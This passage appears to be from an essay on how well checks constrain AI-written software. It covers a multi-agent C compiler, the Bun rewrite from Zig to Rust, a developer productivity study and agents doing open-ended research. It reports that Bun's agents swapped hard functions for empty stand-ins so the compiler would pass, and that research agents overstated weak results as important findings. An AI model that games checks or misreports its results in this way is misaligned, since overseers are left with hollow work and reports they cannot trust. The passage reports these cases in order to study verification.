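The checks differ in what they cover. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions a processor can run, rejects certain kinds of mistake wherever they occur. A test suite checks the output on particular inputs. A proof checker can establish that a program is right on every permitted input, but only as defined by a written statement. If the statement for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the checker will correctly accept a proof that it does.

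### Sixteen agents write a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes one of the most ambitious tests of this approach. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. They worked for two weeks without internet access, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000.

No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a task by creating a small file, worked on its own copy of the code and then merged its changes with the other agents' work. The resulting compiler was 100,000 lines long. It could compile Linux for three types of processor, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

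Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback. He writes that the verifier has to be "nearly perfect", because the agents will otherwise solve the wrong problem. The agents made good progress while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each agent could work on a different test. But compiling Linux was a single task, so all 16 agents kept finding the same bug, fixing it and overwriting each other's work.

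Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to get the agents making progress again. His software compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the resulting system worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If it failed, the software switched some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the fault. A search that halves the number of possible files each round can find one bad file among 1,000 in about ten rounds. This let different agents work on different files.

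Even then, some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. A set of 1,000 files has 499,500 possible pairs, so combinations are harder to check than single files. Near the end, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini introduced stricter automatic testing to keep faulty changes out of the shared code, but he reports that new features and fixes still "frequently broke existing functionality". He tried hard to remove the remaining limitations but only partly succeeded.

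The new compiler has some substantial limitations. For one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, it produced more than 60 kilobytes of code, over Linux's limit of 32, so GCC compiles that stage instead. Its own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still unreliable. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. Carlini does not consider it a replacement for a real compiler.

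The fourth premise would predict this, with progress slowing as the pieces multiply and interfere. But Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 could pass large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 went much further, so the earlier apparent limits applied only to those models. Large human projects also slow down this way when they are poorly structured.

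Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarizes Lattner's view that AI has automated implementation, which makes design and long-term care of the code more important.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun, a popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, consisted mostly of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language in which programmers have to manage memory by hand. Their mistakes kept causing crashes and memory leaks. The language Rust frees memory automatically when a program has finished with it, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, thought that without AI models a rewrite would take three engineers a year and would never have happened.

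*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude did the rewrite in 11 days for about $165,000, or around 31 cents per line of the original code. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5.

The old code specified the behaviour of each file, so the agents did not have to decide what Bun should do. Sumner asked for a close translation that kept the same structure. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run against either the Zig or the Rust version. On Linux they made almost 1.4 million checks. Before translation began, Sumner spent three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and the agents analysed how long each piece of memory needed to last.

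One agent then translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the first agent's reasoning, so that they would not simply accept its explanation. By the end, two reviewers had examined every line and "absolutely none of it worked yet", as Sumner puts it. Sorting out circular dependencies between parts of the program revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. Fixing those allowed the agents to start on the test suite. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

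The agents sometimes satisfied a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to make all the code compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins, which the compiler accepted. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. He usually fixed problems this way, by changing the instructions rather than the code.

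The finished version passed the whole test suite on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and nobody had deleted or skipped a test. It also fixed 128 bugs in the previous version. In one test, the old Bun's memory use grew to 6.7 gigabytes after 2,000 builds, while the new one's levelled off at about 0.6. Anthropic soon put the new version into Claude Code, its programming agent. Willison (2026) checked this independently by finding the unreleased Bun's version number in his own copy of Claude Code.

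The translation passed every test but was not exact. By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the expression inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. The Rust assertion that the agents chose does not run its expression in finished releases. One such expression also updated a record of changed files, so a feature that developers rely on broke in the released program but worked in the version used for debugging.

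Two reviewers, a compiler and more than a million checks had missed these faults. The reviewers may have overlooked the same errors as the translator because all were copies of the same model and the matching text looked right. About 4% of the Rust code is also in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler's guarantees about memory are weaker.

Bun's agents made far more changes than Carlini's without the same reported slowdown. They had a newer model and about eight times the budget, which may explain much of the difference. But they also inherited a structure that people had developed over five years, whereas Carlini's agents had to work out much of the compiler's structure as they went along.

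### More code than finished software

Both projects copied existing software. GCC provided correct answers for the compiler, and the old version of Bun provided them for the new version. Most software has no existing version to copy, so people have to decide what it should do.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied the everyday work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But the developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. On four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately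 and total usage did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues explain this through weak links. Someone still has to choose what to build, review the code and decide that it is ready, and faster coding does not speed up those jobs. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard economic formula shows what that implies. If AI effort A and human effort H have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for illustration, output is

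$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

With A and H both starting at 1, raising A to 2.8 increases output by 24%, and raising it without limit increases output by only 26%. The stacking argument predicts this kind of ceiling, but here it comes from the human work that stays the same, so perfectly regular AI components would face it too.

Commits and releases are imperfect measures, though. The Bun port took 6,778 commits and was due to ship in a single release, yet it replaced most of the program. People who adopt AI tools early may also differ from others in ways the comparison did not capture.

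### Research without a test suite

In research, there is even less to test an agent's work against. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

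The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had understood the questions and proposed ideas much like those in the original research. They tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the ones that failed, and presented these weak negative results as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

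Poor checking does not explain all of this, because even a good verifier cannot help if no draft is good enough to accept. The agents sent their drafts for automated review dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviews identified many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Companies have since released stronger models, which might do better.

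### Where the limit moves

The compiler and the Bun port are strong evidence against the claim that irregular components can support only small or unreliable structures. Large parts of both work well enough for other software to build on, even though no one can say exactly what the model that wrote them will do on every input. Even if nobody can make learned components to specification, as the third premise holds, learned components can make other components that come much closer to meeting a specification.

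The limit is then largely how well someone can specify the product. They have to say what it should do in enough detail for a machine to check it, and the check has to cover the cases that matter. Bun's million checks did not cover the difference between two kinds of assertion. Research, advice and ordinary conversation often have no adequate specification.

This new limit can also change. Since the port, Bun's developers have continuously run a program that feeds unusual inputs to Bun's code and sends any failures to Claude, which proposes a repair for a person to review. The program had run 100 billion times by July and led to about 15 proposed fixes. A crash is a fault whatever the software is meant to do, so this kind of test needs very little specification. Models can also write ordinary tests, but a model that misunderstands the task may make the same mistake in both its program and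 its test, so the faulty program passes.
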